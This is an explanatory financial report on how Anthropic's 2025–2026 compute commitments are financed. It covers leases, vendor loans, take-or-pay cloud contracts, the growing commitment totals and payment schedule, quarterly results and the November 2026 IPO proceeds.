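# How Anthropic's computing build-out of 2025–2026 is financed

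## The claim that the build-out runs on credit

Anthropic develops the Claude AI models and sells access to them, mostly to businesses. Training and running the models takes compute, meaning chips, power and the buildings that hold them. Anthropic owns little of the compute it uses and rents from cloud companies such as Amazon and Google. In late 2025 it began signing far larger contracts, including leases on chips. By November 2026 it had committed to $900.9 billion in purchases and leases, running to 2045 (EconoTimes, *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045*, 2026). Its revenue in the first half of 2026 was $16.28 billion (Kahn, *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, 2026). Chip makers and builders expect to be paid long before 2045, so someone has to provide the money in the meantime.

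Çelik Nimani wrote in issue #75 of the newsletter *Digjitale* (1 September 2026) that equity, the money investors provide in exchange for shares, funded the last two years of AI building, and that credit will fund the next five.

Nimani's examples include Anthropic's contract with Nscale, a British company that rents out AI chips. The contract is worth $45 billion, according to TNW's *Anthropic signs $45B compute deal with Britain’s Nscale*. Nimani also cites a company that rents out GPUs (graphics processing units, the kind of AI chip that Nvidia sells) and borrowed against a contract with Microsoft. This is Lambda, which borrowed about $1 billion, according to TNW's *Lambda inks $1B private debt for Nvidia chip deal* (2026). Another example is lending in stablecoins, crypto tokens that aim to hold a fixed value against the dollar, with GPUs as collateral. Nimani probably meant the exchange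 Bullish, which committed $100 million to such loans in August, as Pratt reported in *Bullish Is Backing $100M in Stablecoin Loans Collateralized by GPUs* (2026).

Lenders in the Lambda deal, which does not involve Anthropic, are counting on Microsoft to keep paying, so the loan is little evidence of what they would lend against Anthropic's promise to pay. The stablecoin loans are real but tiny. At $100 million, they are about one six-hundredth of the $63 billion that a group of banks and an investment firm put behind a single Anthropic chip deal in October.

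The "equity" half of the claim does not fit the biggest builders either. In *Financing the AI boom*, Aldasoro, Doerr and Rees (2026), economists at the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which serves the world's central banks, looked at Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle. They found that leading technology firms had historically paid for much of their investment out of operating cash flow, the money their existing business brings in, and had carried less debt than other companies. They also found that the firms were turning to borrowing because capital spending had outgrown the cash left over. Loans to AI-related companies from private credit funds, which lend directly and mostly keep the loans until they mature, had risen from almost nothing to over $200 billion, and the economists thought they could reach $300–600 billion by 2030. So Nimani is right that these firms are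 moving toward debt, but they are moving from operating cash flow rather than equity.

Equity is a much more accurate description of how a young AI company without decades of profits is financed, and Anthropic kept raising it after September. CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026) reports that the company listed on the Nasdaq on 19 November 2026 and raised $81.3 billion, the largest initial share sale in history. That is more than the $70.7 billion of commitments that EconoTimes lists as due in the twelve months after 30 September. The "next five years" part of the claim is a forecast, and the only evidence about it so far is the contracts that companies have already signed.

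### One rack of chips, paid for in four ways

"Credit" describes the terms of those contracts only loosely. In a hypothetical case, an AI lab wants a rack of chips that costs $4 million, excluding power and the building, and will be useful for about five years.

The lab can buy the rack with cash, paying the chip maker $4 million on the first day and owing nothing afterward. If it raised the cash by selling new shares, the buyers now own part of the lab and have no right to demand their money back. If the lab's customers disappear, its shareholders take the loss.

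The lab can also rent the rack from a cloud company, which buys the hardware and charges the lab $1.5 million a year for three years. Signing the contract commits the lab to $4.5 million in future payments. This is not yet a debt, which is money the lab already owes, usually because it has borrowed it. The cloud company bills the lab as it delivers the capacity. A take-or-pay contract requires the lab to pay a minimum sum even if it doesn't use the rack, while a looser contract lets it cancel with notice.

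Kahn found that Anthropic owes much of its cloud spending whether or not it uses the capacity, while many of its own customers can cut back or leave with little or no notice. But either Anthropic or SpaceX can end their $1.25 billion-a-month agreement on ninety days' notice, according to *Anthropic, Adding It Up* by capefearadvisors.

A lease from a special-purpose vehicle (SPV) involves more parties. A lease gives the tenant the use of a specific asset for a fixed period while the landlord remains the owner. An SPV is a company set up to own particular assets and owe the debt that paid for them. Suppose investors put $400,000 of equity into an SPV and lenders add $3.6 million at 9% interest. The SPV buys the rack and leases it to the lab for five years at $1 million a year. Repaying the loan in five equal annual instalments costs about $926,000 a year, which leaves about $74,000 a year for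 the investors. Over five years they collect about $372,000, slightly less than they put in, so any profit depends on what someone will pay for the rack when the lease ends.

The lab has not borrowed any money here, though the lenders would not have advanced the money without its lease. American accounting rules also require the lab to record the rent it owes as a liability once it can use the rack; until then, the lease is only a commitment.

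If the lab stops paying after two years, the vehicle still owes about $2.34 million. If it can sell the used rack for only $1.5 million, the investors lose their stake and the lenders are about $840,000 short. Lenders who foresee this ask for a backstop, which is a stronger company's promise to pay or take over the lease if the tenant stops paying. A residual-value guarantee is narrower, because the guarantor only makes up the difference if the equipment is worth less than an agreed sum. If that sum is high enough, the guarantor covers the lenders' $840,000 shortfall.

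Finally, the chip maker can lend the lab the $4 million. This is vendor financing, in which a supplier provides money or credit to help a customer buy its products. The lab owns the rack from the start and owes $4 million. If the chip maker adds 9% interest to the debt each year instead of collecting it in cash (capitalised interest), the lab pays nothing for five years and then owes about $6.15 million for a rack that is nearly worn out. The chip maker has supplied the hardware in exchange for a promise of repayment, so it bears the loss if the lab fails.

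Anthropic can be both a tenant and a borrower for the same chips. It leases chips from financing vehicles, and KSL's *Broadcom to lend Anthropic up to $42 billion to lease its chips* reports that Broadcom, which supplies the chips, has agreed to lend it up to that amount towards the leases. The interest is 9%, and it too is added to the debt instead of being paid in cash, according to Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*.

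### Who owns, owes and collects what

| Party | Owns | Owes | Collects |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic | Its models and its cash; little of the hardware it uses | Cloud fees, rent, and any sums it borrows | Fees from users of Claude |
| Cloud companies (Amazon, Google, Microsoft) | Data centers, chips, stakes in Anthropic | Compute to Anthropic; repayment of their own bonds | Anthropic's fees |
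| Chip suppliers (Nvidia, Broadcom) | Chip designs and stock | Chips on order; in some deals, a guarantee | The price of the chips; interest where they lend |
| Leasing vehicles | Chips | Loan repayments | Rent from Anthropic |
| Neoclouds (Lambda, Nscale, CoreWeave) | Mostly GPUs | Loan repayments, and rent where they lease the building | Fees from AI companies and cloud companies |
| Building owners (TeraWulf, Hut 8) | Land, buildings, power connections | Construction loans and bonds | Rent |
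| Lenders | Loans and bonds, often with a claim on chips or buildings | Returns to their own investors or depositors | Interest and repayments |

*Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026) drew on the prospectus that Anthropic published on 26 October ahead of its share sale. Amazon, Google and Microsoft sell Anthropic compute, have invested heavily in it, buy its models and compete with it. Anthropic warned investors that these suppliers might put their own need for chips first. Most holders of Anthropic's non-voting Class N shares are "strategic business partners" (Anthropic, *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement*, 2026).

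The Bank for International Settlements (BIS) uses the term "circular financing" for deals in which a chip maker or cloud company takes a stake in an AI lab and the lab commits to buying chips or computing for years. In June the BIS warned that companies often disclose the terms poorly and that a borrower might pledge the same asset more than once (Quartz, 2026). Two lenders would then each believe they could seize the same chips. But circular financing is not necessarily credit, because a supplier that buys shares has no claim to repayment.

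The borrowing is easiest to see in leasing vehicles, such as the one in the $63 billion deal described in Broadcom's *Bank of America, Blackstone, Citi and Morgan Stanley Announce Landmark $63 Billion* (2026). A new SPV will buy Broadcom's AI chips and networking equipment and lease them to Anthropic, with deliveries starting in 2027. Bank of America, Citi and Morgan Stanley are arranging the first-lien debt, which has the first claim on the assets. The investment firm Blackstone is the only provider of the committed part of the second-lien debt, which has the second claim. Broadcom supports the residual value of the equipment up to an amount equal to the first-lien debt.

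The design resembles one that *Financing the AI infrastructure boom* (2026), a BIS paper, described in March for the biggest cloud companies. A vehicle raises equity from sponsors and debt from private lenders, builds or buys a data center, and relies on a cloud company's long lease to repay the debt. The cloud company typically holds a minority stake and may add guarantees. The BIS economists call this "shadow borrowing" because the obligations work much like debt but mostly stay off the cloud company's balance sheet. The large difference in Anthropic's case is that the chip supplier provides the support for the $63 billion vehicle, whereas lenders in the BIS description rely on the tenant's own credit rating.

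Neoclouds, companies whose main business is renting out AI chips, borrow in their own names. CoreWeave, for example, buys thousands of GPUs and then uses them as collateral for loans from banks or private credit firms, according to 9fin. One such loan was fully amortizing, meaning CoreWeave repays the principal in instalments over the loan's life, so the lenders depend less on the resale value of old chips. Neoclouds also raise equity. Nscale raised $1.1 billion from backers including Nvidia and Nokia before it borrowed $1.4 billion, according to City AM's *Nscale bags $1.4bn loan as AI infrastructure shifts to private credit*.

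The building may belong to yet another party. The law firm Cleary Gottlieb explains that some owners supply only a "powered shell", a structure with electricity, and the tenant brings the servers. Aldasoro and colleagues use a rule of thumb that the structure accounts for about a quarter of the spending on a new data center and the equipment for the rest. A single site can therefore carry two sets of debt, with different borrowers and different collateral.

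Anthropic's reported $35 billion contract with Lambda, which was not part of the Microsoft loan, has this layered structure. Tom's Guide's *Anthropic just made a staggering $35 billion bet on Claude* reports that Hut 8 is developing the site in Nueces County, Texas, Nvidia is supplying the chips, and Anthropic gets about 350 megawatts of capacity. A lender to Lambda takes a risk on Anthropic if it relies on this contract for repayment, but not if it lends against Lambda's Microsoft contract.

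Banks, private credit funds, insurers and bond investors are at the far end of the financing chain. The Information's *Nvidia's New Hedge Against Chip Competitors* reports that data-center developers and neoclouds had sold $71.9 billion of securities in 26 deals since May 2025 in the 144A market alone, an American market for private placements open only to large institutions. Nvidia has also signed memoranda of understanding with financiers that aim to bring in more than $500 billion of outside money for AI infrastructure, according to the law firm BCLP. The memoranda express an intention to arrange that money, so it doesn't yet count as lending.

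Many of these lenders are new to financing chips. The research firm SemiAnalysis argues that most banks still have a poor grasp of the economics of AI computing and rely instead on a customer with a strong credit rating or on a backstop. If so, they may care more about who guarantees the payments than about the hardware.

A single Anthropic deal can combine equity, a lease, a loan from a supplier and a bank loan to another party, so classifying the whole build-out as "equity" or "credit" explains very little. Each deal needs to be examined separately to establish whether the borrower is Anthropic or a company counting on Anthropic's payments, what secures the debt, and who has promised to pay if the customer cannot. The type of security matters because a chip loses most of its value within years, a building can outlast several tenants, and a contract's value depends on the customer's ability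 to pay.

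## How much Anthropic has promised to pay, when, and how firmly

Between 6 September and 10 November 2026, the press published six totals for what Anthropic had promised to spend on compute. The last was nearly three-quarters higher than the first, both because Anthropic had signed new contracts in the meantime and because the journalists counted different things.

The Information's *How Anthropic Clinched $517 Billion in Compute Deals in 11 Months* gave the first total, $517 billion. Reuters then saw a confidential draft of the prospectus and reported $518 billion in a story that KSL ran as *Anthropic's $518 billion AI buildout hinges largely on deals*. Anthropic left the total blank in the prospectus it published on 26 October, and Forlini and Kahn, both writing for Fortune, gave very different figures. Anthropic added the total on 2 November, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic reveals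 US$ 895.4 billion in AI commitments* (2026), and raised it on 10 November, according to EconoTimes.

| Date (2026) | Source | Total | What it counts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 6 September | The Information | $517 billion | Compute deals from an eleven-month period |
| 29 September | KSL | At least $518 billion | Contracts with six partners over about a decade |
| 26 October | Forlini | $542–567 billion | $417 billion of contracts, plus an estimate for chip capacity from 2028 |
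| 26 October | Kahn | Up to $750 billion | At least $475 billion of cloud purchases, plus chip leases |
| 2 November | Radar Digital | $895.4 billion | All purchase commitments and leases, mostly for compute |
| 10 November | EconoTimes | $900.9 billion | The same, updated |

### Why the totals differ

The six partners in the Reuters story are Google ($111.1 billion), Amazon ($110 billion), Microsoft ($31.4 billion), Broadcom ($161.2 billion of equipment leases), SpaceX's AI business xAI (up to $84.5 billion) and the chip maker AMD (over $20 billion). The amounts add up to $518.2 billion. Reuters calls this total a minimum, but the SpaceX figure is a maximum, so the real minimum was lower. The Information's total is almost the same, but it counts deals by when Anthropic made them, so the near match may be chance.

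Kahn's $475 billion includes $389.9 billion for Amazon, Google, Microsoft and SpaceX, plus amounts for Nscale and Lambda. It also includes the maximum for SpaceX, which had risen to $120.5 billion by October. Kahn doesn't itemize the other $275 billion, but two figures from the same filing add up to almost exactly that amount. One is $125.2 billion of rent for chips, which Forlini reports. The other is $150 billion, the top of Anthropic's estimate for extra capacity on tensor processing units (TPUs), Google's AI chips.

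Anthropic expects to receive that TPU capacity between 2028 and 2031 and to pay $125–150 billion for it, depending on prices and on how much arrives. Zinner (2026) points out in *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic* that the company leaves this estimate out of its own table of commitments. Forlini includes it, which raises the total from $417 billion to $542–567 billion.

Forlini writes that Anthropic signed a $417 billion deal with various providers on 31 December 2025. But Global Data Center Hub (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion*, gives the company's commitments at the end of 2025 as $54.6 billion of purchases and $50.2 billion of leases that had not begun. These total about $105 billion, so they cannot include a $417 billion deal.

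Anthropic's annual balance sheet is dated 31 December, and annual accounts usually include a note on large contracts signed after that date. The $417 billion is probably the sum of many such contracts from the first months of 2026. The timing fits, because Anthropic signed its big Google contract in March and its Amazon contract in April, and by 30 June its purchase commitments had reached $265.6 billion and its commitments on leases that had not yet begun had reached $321.4 billion.

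New contracts and wider counting both contributed to the rise from $518 billion to $900.9 billion. Between the draft that Reuters saw and the November amendments, Anthropic's minimum commitment to Google rose by $10.2 billion, its minimum commitment to Microsoft by $13.5 billion, and its maximum commitment to SpaceX by $36 billion. Together, these changes account for about $60 billion of the $383 billion increase.

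The November totals also include all suppliers outside the six, as well as building and power contracts that last up to twenty years. About $85 billion of Kahn's cloud total is for suppliers such as Nscale and Lambda, and at least the Nscale contract was older than the Reuters story. EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $895 Billion in Infrastructure Commitments Run Through 2045* (2026) notes that the two totals also cover different periods. Still, much of the increase came from new business. Global Data Center Hub reports that agreements Anthropic signed or amended after 30 June added about $245 billion in minimum payments, though the Reuters total may already have included some of them.

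The $5.5 billion that Anthropic added between 2 and 10 November is small by comparison, and EconoTimes does not link it to a specific supplier.

### When the payments fall due

EconoTimes reports that Anthropic expects to incur $451.6 billion of the $900.9 billion before the end of 2030, including $70.7 billion due in the twelve months after 30 September 2026. Nearly all the rest falls between 2031 and 2045.

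| Period | Amount due | Average per year |
| --- | --- | --- |
| October 2026 to September 2027 | $70.7 billion | $70.7 billion |
| October 2027 to December 2030 | $380.9 billion | About $117 billion |
| 2031 to 2045 | About $449 billion | About $30 billion |

The first year's bill is slightly more than Anthropic would earn in a year at its third-quarter rate. The average annual bill over the following three years is about two-thirds higher than the first year's, so the hardest period starts in late 2027.

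The low average after 2030 is misleading because nobody has yet signed for most of the chips that Anthropic's buildings will need in those years. If the minimum payments to Google, Amazon and Microsoft are spread evenly over their contracts, only about $118 billion falls after 2030. The Broadcom chip leases last five years, and those that Anthropic had signed by June begin no later than 2028, so the chip rent should mostly be over by 2033. The remaining commitments for later years must be largely for buildings and power. Global Data Center Hub quotes Anthropic's strategy as "to secure data center capacity early while deferring larger accelerator investments" (accelerators are AI chips). A building that Anthropic has rented until 2045 will need several generations of chips.

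Anthropic's existing contracts could also cost more than the November total of $900.9 billion. Radar Digital reports a further $150–175 billion of estimated payments under agreements without a fixed value. The TPU capacity for 2028–2031 accounts for $125–150 billion of this, and other agreements for about $25 billion. Adding these estimates to the November total gives between $1.05 trillion and $1.08 trillion.

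Power costs could add more. According to Global Data Center Hub, some of the twenty-year contracts raise prices every year and pass fuel costs on to Anthropic without a cap. Some of the planned sites will have their own natural-gas power plants, so Anthropic is exposed to gas prices there. It has also guaranteed up to $500 million of a data-center company's power purchases and publicly promised to cover any increase in consumers' electricity prices that its data centers cause.

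### What each supplier can demand

The table gives the most recent amount available for each of the six partners. Sean (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds*, took the figures for the three cloud companies from the 2 November amendment. The SpaceX terms come from Zinner's reading of the October filing, and the Broadcom and AMD amounts come from the September draft that Reuters saw.

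| Supplier | Amount | Dates | How Anthropic can get out |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Google | At least $121.3 billion (September draft: $111.1 billion) | April 2026 to July 2033 | Only if Google seriously breaches the contract and does not put it right |
| Amazon | At least $110.0 billion | May 2026 to April 2036 | Only if Amazon seriously breaches the contract and does not put it right |
| Microsoft | At least $44.9 billion (September draft: $31.4 billion) | November 2026 to June 2033 | After a serious breach, or for any block of capacity that Microsoft has not delivered |
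| Broadcom-related leases | $161.2 billion | Five years per lease | Only after a default |
| SpaceX | Up to $120.5 billion (September draft: $84.5 billion) | Into 2029 | On 90 days' notice, once the fixed periods end in January and March 2027 |
| AMD | Over $20 billion | — | — |

The contracts with the three cloud companies are take-or-pay and guarantee them at least $276.2 billion in total. Sean calculates that this comes to roughly $34 billion a year if Anthropic spends evenly over each contract.

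The contracts with Google and Amazon have an explicit clause for a shortfall. The draft prospectus puts it this way: "If our actual spend falls short, we must pay Google the difference". Suppose Anthropic uses only $90 billion of Google's services by July 2033. It pays $90 billion for what it used and another $31.3 billion to reach the minimum, so everything it used has in effect cost about 35% more. If it uses $130 billion of services, it pays $130 billion and the clause never comes into play. (The real contract allows for certain adjustments and exceptions, which this example ignores.)

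The clause also affects which supplier Anthropic would drop first. While Anthropic is on course to fall short of the minimum, using more of Google's capacity costs it nothing extra, because each dollar of use takes a dollar off the final top-up. If demand fell, it would make sense for Anthropic to move work to Google and Amazon and give notice to SpaceX. Forlini describes software that Anthropic built to assign work to different clouds and types of chip, which should make this easier. So a supplier with a weak contract could lose far more business in a downturn than one with a strong contract, even if both offer the same capacity at the same price.

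The minimums bind Anthropic more tightly than the original announcements suggested, at least in Amazon's case. Axios' *Anthropic bites back in the compute wars with Amazon partnership* (2026) reported in April that Anthropic would spend more than $100 billion over ten years for "up to" 5 gigawatts of capacity, which set a minimum for the spending but only a maximum for the capacity. For Google, Zinner had earlier cited a report of $200 billion over five years. That is far above the minimum in the prospectus, but it isn't clear that the two figures cover the same agreements.

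The cloud companies can collect these minimums only after they build and deliver the capacity, and Sean stresses that this step is not yet complete. Microsoft told investors in late October that some of the GPU capacity it rents from others was running late. Its contract with Anthropic leaves the risk of delay with Microsoft, because Anthropic can cancel any capacity that Microsoft has not delivered. Anthropic bears the risk of weak demand once the capacity is delivered.

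Anthropic has reasons to accept such terms. It typically has to arrange compute 12 to 18 months in advance, and it says it has underestimated its needs in the past. At the DealBook Summit in December 2025, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that Anthropic would lose customers to competitors if it bought too little compute and could be unable to pay if it bought too much. According to EconoTimes, he said the company therefore plans around a low-growth scenario, near the 10th percentile of its forecasts.

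Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*, quotes Anthropic as saying that compute under short-term commitments "currently costs significantly more" than comparable compute under its multi-year contracts. Anthropic spent $5.0 billion on short-term compute in the third quarter of 2026.

### How much Anthropic could avoid paying

According to the draft that Reuters saw, about 80% of the $518 billion is either non-cancelable or payable regardless of use. The story doesn't list the contracts that make up the 80%, but they are almost certainly the Google, Amazon and Microsoft contracts and the Broadcom leases, which total $413.7 billion, or 79.8% of the $518 billion. SpaceX and AMD account for the rest. With the newer amounts in the table, the firm share drops to about 76%, mainly because the SpaceX contracts have grown by $36 billion.

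That percentage covers only six partners. Anthropic gave a different measure for the full $895.4 billion on 2 November. Radar Digital reports that $213.8 billion of that total, or 24%, is in agreements that one side has a right to terminate or that depend on conditions being met before work starts. The supplier may still have to find financing, secure a site or get regulatory approval. If the supplier can't, the contract may end, and Anthropic would then owe nothing under it but wouldn't get the compute.

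Anthropic warns that some suppliers need outside financing to buy chips and develop sites, and that they may deliver late, deliver less or not deliver at all if that financing becomes unavailable or more expensive. Part of the $895.4 billion therefore depends on credit that lenders have not yet agreed to provide.

Very little of the uncertainty is in the near future. These conditional or terminable agreements account for about $4.3 billion, or 6%, of the $69.8 billion that the 2 November filing listed for the first twelve months, and about 25% of the amount listed for later periods.

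The $4.3 billion also suggests that the SpaceX contracts are not in this group, even though Anthropic can leave them on 90 days' notice. Zinner reports that they will cost about $3.1 billion a month once SpaceX has delivered all the capacity, which Anthropic expects in December 2026. Two months at that rate would cost more than $4.3 billion. Perhaps Anthropic counted only the months it cannot cancel, or perhaps it left the contracts out of the $213.8 billion because its right to cancel only begins in 2027. In the second case, Anthropic could avoid paying tens of billions of dollars more than the $213.8 billion.

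### Why leases that have not begun are missing from the balance sheet

Anthropic spent $482 million on property and equipment in the first half of 2026, while its signed leases that had not yet begun grew from $50.2 billion to $321.4 billion, according to Global Data Center Hub. None of that $321.4 billion was on its balance sheet as a debt, because a tenant records its rent as a liability only once it can use the equipment. Until then, the owner still owes the tenant the equipment, and the tenant owes no rent for it. Anthropic does have to describe large leases of this kind in the notes to its accounts.

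On the day the lease begins, the tenant records an asset, which is its right to use the equipment, and a liability for the rent it still has to pay. The liability is smaller than the sum of the payments because rent due in five years is worth less than rent due today. An AI lab that leases the hypothetical rack for five years, paying $1 million at the end of each year, would record a liability of about $3.9 million at an interest rate of 9%. It would record the other $1.1 million as interest over the five years.

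Interest may explain the gap between two of the figures for chip rent. Reuters reports $161.2 billion for the Broadcom-related leases, while Forlini reports $125.2 billion over five years, "excluding interest", which is 22% less. Removing interest at 9% a year from five equal yearly payments also reduces their total by 22%. The match could be a coincidence, since neither article explains how Anthropic calculated its figure or confirms that both figures cover the same leases.

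American accounting rules treat a contract as a lease only if it gives the customer control over specific equipment. A customer that buys computing from whatever machines the cloud company chooses is normally buying a service, and it records what it owes as the supplier delivers. So most of the $121.3 billion minimum with Google may never appear on Anthropic's balance sheet as one large debt, even though Anthropic cannot get out of it. If the contract were a lease on the same terms, the whole amount, minus interest, would appear as soon as the lease began.

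Anthropic will add the chip leases to its balance sheet in stages. The research group Epoch AI expects the lenders behind one set of TPU racks to release their money in about 16 installments over a little more than a year, as the racks are deployed. The leases that Anthropic had signed by June begin between 2026 and 2028, so its reported liabilities will rise steeply in those years even if it signs nothing new.

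## Anthropic's own cash from revenue, share sales and bank credit

Anthropic can pay for compute with money from its customers, shareholders and banks before it needs a loan from a supplier. By late November 2026, nearly all the money it had on hand came from shareholders. In the first half of the year, its business brought in $3.9 billion more cash than it used. On 20 November, it received about $117.6 billion, before fees, from selling shares.

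### A profit in one quarter and a loss in the next

Anthropic's revenue grew from $41 million in 2023 to $386 million in 2024 and $4.6 billion in 2025, according to IANS's *AI firm Anthropic files for Nasdaq IPO, reports $16.3 billion half-year revenue* (2026). By the third quarter of 2026, its monthly revenue exceeded the total for 2025.

| Quarter of 2026 | Revenue | Operating result |
| --- | --- | --- |
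| January to March | $4.7 billion | Loss of about $1.7 billion |
| April to June | $11.6 billion | Profit of $974 million |
| July to September | $17.0 billion | Loss of $567 million |

The operating result is revenue minus the cost of running the business, before interest, tax and changes in the value of financial instruments. Rijo reports it for the second and third quarters, along with a $693 million operating loss for the first half. The first-quarter loss in the table is the first-half result minus the second-quarter result.

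Anthropic's revenue rose by $5.4 billion from the second quarter to the third, but its operating costs rose by $6.9 billion, turning a profit into a loss. It attributed the loss mainly to $5.0 billion of short-term compute and $2.0 billion of charges for its donation matching program. These total $7.0 billion, about as much as the rise in costs, but they may not explain all of it, because Anthropic may also have bought some short-term compute in the second quarter.

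The donation charges did not use cash, and without them Anthropic would have made an operating profit of about $1.4 billion. The short-term compute was a real expense, but Anthropic paid more for it than it pays under its multi-year contracts. If the same capacity had cost, say, a third less, Anthropic would have saved about $1.7 billion and ended the quarter with a profit of $1.1 billion, even after the donation charges. The long-term contracts should improve its margins, as long as it has enough work for the capacity.

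Revenue growth also slowed, from 144% between the first and second quarters to 47% between the second and third. In *Anthropic's financials are surprisingly strong*, Williams (2026) calls the reason for the slowdown the biggest open question about the company's finances and raises the possibility that demand for its products is nearing saturation. The $5.0 billion bill is some evidence against that, since a company with idle machines would have no reason to rent more at a premium. But Anthropic may have used much of the extra capacity to train models rather than serve customers.

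Training and research take most of Anthropic's compute. Kahn reports that in the first half of 2026 the company spent $2.4 billion on serving customers and $9.7 billion on computing and infrastructure for developing future models. The cost of serving customers rose by 135% from a year earlier, while revenue rose by 1,300%. If Anthropic got into trouble, it would have less room than most companies to cut its research budget first, because it would still owe the minimum payments in its take-or-pay contracts.

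Kahn also reports that Anthropic says it makes more than two dollars of revenue for every dollar it spends on computing infrastructure, but Kahn's figures for the first half give only about $1.35. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Lists Remaining Performance Obligations and Commitments* (2026) puts first-half compute and infrastructure costs lower, at $8.9 billion, which would give $1.82. Anthropic may be using a narrower measure of cost or a more recent period.

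Revenue also overstates what Anthropic has available to spend on compute. Sales through cloud companies made up 48% of first-half revenue, or about $7.8 billion, according to an interview with the research firm PitchBook in EconoTimes' *PitchBook says accounting drives Anthropic's $80.7 billion loss* (2026). Anthropic records these sales at the full price and treats the cloud company's fee as an expense. If a customer pays $100 for Claude through a cloud company that keeps $20, Anthropic reports $100 of revenue but has $80 to spend. This affects comparisons of its revenue with its compute bills, but not its operating result.

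### Why the net loss was $80.7 billion

Anthropic's net loss for the first half of 2026 was more than a hundred times its operating loss. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue*, attributes $72.4 billion of the net loss to a rise in the value of Anthropic's convertible notes, which are loans that the lender can turn into shares on agreed terms.

Suppose an investor lends a company $1 billion on a note that converts into 100 million shares, or $10 a share. If the shares rise to $50, the note is worth $5 billion. A company that carries the note at its current value raises its liability from $1 billion to $5 billion and reports a $4 billion loss, even though it has paid nothing out. When the investor converts, the company issues the 100 million shares and the liability disappears.

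So Anthropic reports a larger loss on these notes when investors think the company is doing better. The same thing probably happened in 2025, when an accounting charge made up $34 billion of Anthropic's $42 billion net loss, according to Dina (2026) in *'We must pay Google the difference'*.

Other shareholders bear the cost of these losses, which don't reduce the cash available for compute. In the example, the investor gets $5 billion of shares for $1 billion, so everyone else owns a smaller part of the company.

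The operating loss and the charge on the notes together explain about $73.1 billion of the net loss. Neither Nolan nor PitchBook itemizes the other $7.7 billion, which must also come from outside the operating result. It can't have used much of the business's cash, because operating cash flow for the half-year was positive, at $3.9 billion. Operating cash flow is the cash a business takes in from customers minus what it pays to operate, which under American accounting rules normally includes interest and taxes.

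A company can have an operating loss and still take in more cash than it pays out, because some expenses, such as shares given to employees, require no cash, some customers pay in advance, and some bills are not yet due. After spending $482 million on property and equipment, Anthropic had about $3.4 billion left over from the half-year. It could therefore pay for the compute it was using at the time without drawing on its savings, but its compute payments are about to grow much faster than its past spending did.

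### What private investors put in

Anthropic raised $108 billion in three private funding rounds between September 2025 and May 2026, and then more than that in November.

| Date | Share sale | Raised for Anthropic | Main buyers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| September 2025 | Series F | $13 billion | Financial investors, including GIC |
| February 2026 | Series G | $30 billion | Led by GIC |
| May 2026 | Series H | $65 billion | Led by Altimeter, Dragoneer, Greenoaks and Sequoia |
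| November 2026 | Public offering | $91.6 billion | Public investors |
| November 2026 | Private placement | $26.0 billion | Seven suppliers |

GIC is Singapore's sovereign wealth fund, and the firms that led Series H are also financial investors with no compute to sell. The private placement is the only sale in the table that went entirely to suppliers. It makes up about 12% of the $225.6 billion total, but suppliers may have contributed a larger share, since a lead investor usually provides only part of a round and suppliers can invest in the rest.

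Anthropic said its private rounds would partly fund compute. It planned to spend the Series G money on research, products and infrastructure. When it announced Series H, Anthropic (2026) expected the money to pay for safety research, more compute and the expansion of its products and partnerships.

Anthropic spent little of this money right away. Blake (2026), in *Anthropic IPO S-1 Shows $80.7B Loss on $16.3B Revenue*, reports that it had $112.4 billion in cash and had raised $141.1 billion in total. Both figures are probably for 30 June, the date on which the accounts in the October prospectus ended. The cash figure is consistent with Williams' finding that only two non-bank companies, Google and Berkshire Hathaway, had larger cash reserves at the end of June.

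If both figures are right, Anthropic had used up about $29 billion of investors' money since its founding in 2021. That looks small next to the $141.1 billion investors had put in, partly because the $65 billion from Series H had arrived only about a month earlier. The $141.1 billion is about $33 billion more than the three rounds raised. The difference presumably comes from earlier rounds and from convertible notes, which started out as loans.

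### What the public offering raised

On 17 November 2026, in the third amendment to its prospectus, Anthropic proposed to sell 825 million shares at $70 to $78 each, including 23.6 million owned by existing shareholders. At the top price, the sale would have raised $64.35 billion.

Demand was strong enough for Anthropic to raise both numbers a day later, to $83 a share and 980 million shares (Anthropic, 2026). AP's *Anthropic prices its IPO at $83 per share* (2026) reports that this price valued the company at $1.5 trillion. The shares opened the next day at about $111, 34% above the offer price, according to Euronews' *Anthropic shares open 34% above IPO price in Nasdaq debut* (2026).

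The banks that managed the sale also bought 147 million more shares from Anthropic, the most their option allowed. Anthropic (2026) reported the final amounts when the sale closed on 20 November.

| Shares sold | Number | Value at $83 | Who received the money |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| New shares in the public offering | 1,103.4 million | $91.6 billion | Anthropic |
| Existing shares in the public offering | 23.6 million | $2.0 billion | The shareholders who sold them |
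| New non-voting shares in the private placement | 313.3 million | $26.0 billion | Anthropic |

The $81.3 billion that CBS News reported on the first day of trading covers the original 980 million shares. It includes $2.0 billion that went to existing shareholders but excludes the banks' option and the private placement. Anthropic itself raised $117.6 billion before fees, including the placement.

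The buyers in the placement were AMD, Broadcom, Google, Micron, Microsoft, Nvidia and an arm of the chipmaker TSMC. They paid the same $83 a share as the public and supplied about 22% of the money Anthropic received.

Anthropic gained nothing when its share price jumped on the first day of trading. The gain went to the investors who had bought at $83. If Anthropic had sold the shares in its public offering at the opening price, it would have received about $31 billion more, over twice what the banks have reportedly agreed to lend it.

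The announcement of the closing names no purpose for the money. Anthropic can use it for anything, including rent on chips.

Adding the $117.6 billion to the $112.4 billion that Anthropic probably held in June gives about $230 billion, ignoring the banks' fees and whatever Anthropic gained or spent between July and November. The total is more than three times the $70.7 billion of commitments due in the twelve months after 30 September, and about half of the $451.6 billion due before the end of 2030. If Anthropic had no revenue and no other expenses, the $230 billion would cover its commitments until about the start of 2029. So for the next two years, the lenders and landlords who depend on Anthropic's payments are relying largely on money its shareholders have already put in.

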